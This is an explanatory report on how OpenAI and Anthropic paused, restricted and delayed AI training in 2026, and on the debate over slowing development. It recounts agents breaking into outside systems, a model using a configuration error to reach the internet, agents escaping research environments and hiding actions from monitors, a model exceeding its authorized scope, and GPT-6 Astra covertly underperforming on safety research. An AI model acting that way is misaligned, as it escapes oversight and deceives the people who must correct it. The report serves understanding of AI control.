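OpenAI began to monitor everything Astra does with tools for outside customers, a stronger safeguard that a lab concerned only with speed would have had little reason to add. Safety monitoring requires 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web (2026). At that rate, chips that could run 120 agents without monitoring can run only 100 with it.

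### Pauses and restarts

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests, and both labs paused some of their training. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The table shows the main restrictions at OpenAI and a later delay at Anthropic.

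| Date in 2026 | Lab | What it stopped, restricted or delayed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Paused for two weeks, then resumed under stronger controls |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Research on Astra outside high-security environments | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on October 1 without internet access |
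| Late September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | Postponed from November to January |

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems and found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

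OpenAI evidently used the pause to improve its security, but outsiders had little chance to check whether it had done enough before it restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted on October 1 but didn't announce it until October 23. On October 22, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

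The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the decision delayed the company by two to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have released GPT-6.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 during that time.

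Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if security hasn't improved enough by January. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. OpenAI has often led its closest rival by less than that, so Anthropic could lose first place because of the delay.

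Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company had sold shares to the public. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because a broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined a major stock index.

### Where the restricted chips went

In the week after the August 7 restriction, OpenAI used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models. It used 17.2% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

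These percentages also show roughly how OpenAI had divided the chips. The other models must have been using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, because their 17.2% increase offset 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra-class models. The table shows what happened to every 100 chips in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed.

| Chips used for | Before the restriction | A week later |
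|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

How much this slowed OpenAI depends on how useful the work on other models was. If an hour of computing on another model contributed as much to OpenAI's next frontier model as an hour on Astra, the contribution from this work fell by about 2%. It fell by about 14% if that hour contributed half as much, and by 59% if it contributed nothing. The true figure is probably well below 59%, because researchers can test many ideas on smaller models and apply the successful ones later. But some improvements work only at large scale, so the restriction probably reduced the contribution by more than 2%.

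The 59.2% figure may also be a misleading measure of how much ordinary research OpenAI stopped. The company had already shut down and restricted its training systems in July, so the fall started from a reduced level. Most of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 went to testing security and safety improvements, and some of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests.

A partial pause can keep a dangerous model out of a poorly protected environment, which was the purpose of OpenAI's restriction. It does much less to slow a lab's research as a whole. A government that wanted to slow AI progress would have to limit the total computing power that labs use to make models more capable, or restrict the chips that a pause frees to certain uses, such as safety research.

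Anthropic's delay has the same weakness, because its smaller research projects continue. Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

### More people on safety work

Both labs moved staff toward safety in 2026. At OpenAI, the workweeks staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new employees and partly because researchers changed projects. OpenAI says no other major research area grew by as many workweeks, and that growth sped up noticeably after July.

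The 77% figure doesn't measure safety's share of the research. If safety accounted for 100 of every 1,000 workweeks in January and all other work grew by 20%, a 77% increase would have raised safety's share from 10% to only 14%. The figure also excludes agents' work, which grew much faster than human work at OpenAI that year. If capabilities researchers gained more from agents than safety researchers did, total effort could have shifted toward capabilities even while more people worked on safety.

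At Anthropic, dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring by the end of November, and more than 100 other employees were moving. The company also began to train its sensitive models on isolated computer clusters, which makes them harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Anthropic is giving up some capabilities research for this work, so the shift is more convincing than a promise. But Amodei announced the shift himself, and the number of weaknesses means little unless we know how serious they were.

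### The calls to slow down

Lab employees made the first big public appeal in July 2026 with their "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for international coordination. The following month, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the industry to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the labs, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement.

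Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make the labs' own safety policies mandatory, with outside auditors to enforce them.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). At the end of September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, the United States had passed no new laws on the subject, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

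Earlier in the year, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could verify it. It was reluctant to stop alone because it thought that would mostly change who was in front. Verification would be difficult because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will accept a limited disadvantage on its own, but the delay is far from the kind of pause Anthropic described.

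In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed rules that would directly restrict research automation. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a significantly better model to develop the next one. Regulators could extend the period, and safety work would get limited exceptions. If a lab finished such a model every 180 days, it would have to do a third to half of its capabilities research with the older model. Amodei compared the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

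OpenAI proposed limits on superhuman AI the same day. A lab would have to prove its safeguards before moving to the next level, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing. Amodei wanted Congress to create the rules and give an authority the power to block dangerous releases, while OpenAI didn't specify in its proposal what the government's role would be.

### Objections to slowing down

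Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic support his view to some extent, since those labs also acted without a binding agreement. But all of these delays were fairly short, so they don't show that a lab would hold back a model for a year while its rivals continued.

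Meta's leaders have shown some concern about the danger. After reports of a major mathematical result by Claude, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said that people must not accept a society controlled by AI.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from smaller ones. He argued that big labs can afford the fixed cost of audits and assessments, but businesses that build many small custom models can't. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he left regulators to set the threshold. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture, because capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas AI regulation has become a prominent public issue.

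Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. The labs have financial interests too. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would help them because each new model costs more than the last, and investors could more easily see how the companies might become profitable. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes the timing of Pachocki's warning as a little suspicious, since cheaper models were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. These motives are a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but they don't reduce the risks.

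An agreement among the labs to slow down might also violate antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit their output. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A law requiring every lab to slow down would avoid this problem, which is another reason for the labs to ask for one.

Some critics think Amodei isn't worried enough. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

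### Whether automation also speeds up safety research

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety as well as capabilities. Pachocki says the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defenses. Kahn calls this circular, because it treats more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. The argument makes more sense if someone else will build dangerous systems anyway, but then it depends on there being no agreement of the kind Pachocki himself wants.

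The best evidence for automated safety research is still Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models, which was cheap enough that a lab could run many like it at once. But Claude is less impressive when a researcher is already on the right track. In 127 moments from real research sessions where the researcher's next move was strong, a Claude judge rated the models' suggestions better than the researcher's move only about 20% of the time.

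An agent may also perform worse on safety research than on other research. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that, in an OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when matched coding tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research.

Automation could therefore speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capabilities research. Suppose a lab's next model needs a year of each at human speed. If agents make capabilities research twice as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, the model is ready after six months and its safeguards after eight. The lab then has to wait two months or go ahead without them. Amodei's proposals would give safety researchers a head start. For the first 14 days after training a model, a company could use it for safety work but not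 to improve capabilities.

### How much is due to rivalry over coding

Competition clearly affects safety decisions, but most of the evidence concerns competition in general rather than competition in coding or automated AI research. Anthropic's February policy depends on its lead over other developers, and a lab could fear losing such a lead even if coding were one market among several. OpenAI also faced pressure from falling prices and from customers who could easily switch models.

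Coding skill is more directly connected to the pauses. A model that is very good with software is also better at finding security flaws, including those in the environment meant to contain it. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its cyber abilities and stopped training in September because a model had reached the internet. Labs would face this danger even without rivals, though rivalry gives them a reason to build such models sooner.

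The timing doesn't suggest a simple trade-off between coding and safety either. OpenAI made coding a priority in March 2026, and its safety work grew through September. The July incidents are the most likely reason that growth sped up, and nobody knows how much more safety work OpenAI would have done without Anthropic close behind. There is no public evidence that either lab cut a particular test short because its rival had released a better coding agent. But labs would normally keep such decisions private, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that they didn't happen.

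The best evidence for a link to automated research comes from the restrictions that the labs' leaders want governments to impose. Amodei proposed a waiting period before labs use new models in AI development and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He evidently thinks that faster research is dangerous and that some labs won't give it up voluntarily.

Anthropic also announced its delay when it was ahead on several tests, including a leading coding benchmark. Being careful is easier for a leader than for a lab that is trying to catch up. If OpenAI or Google overtakes Anthropic before January and Anthropic's safeguards still aren't ready, whether it extends the delay will be a better test of how much rivalry affects safety.
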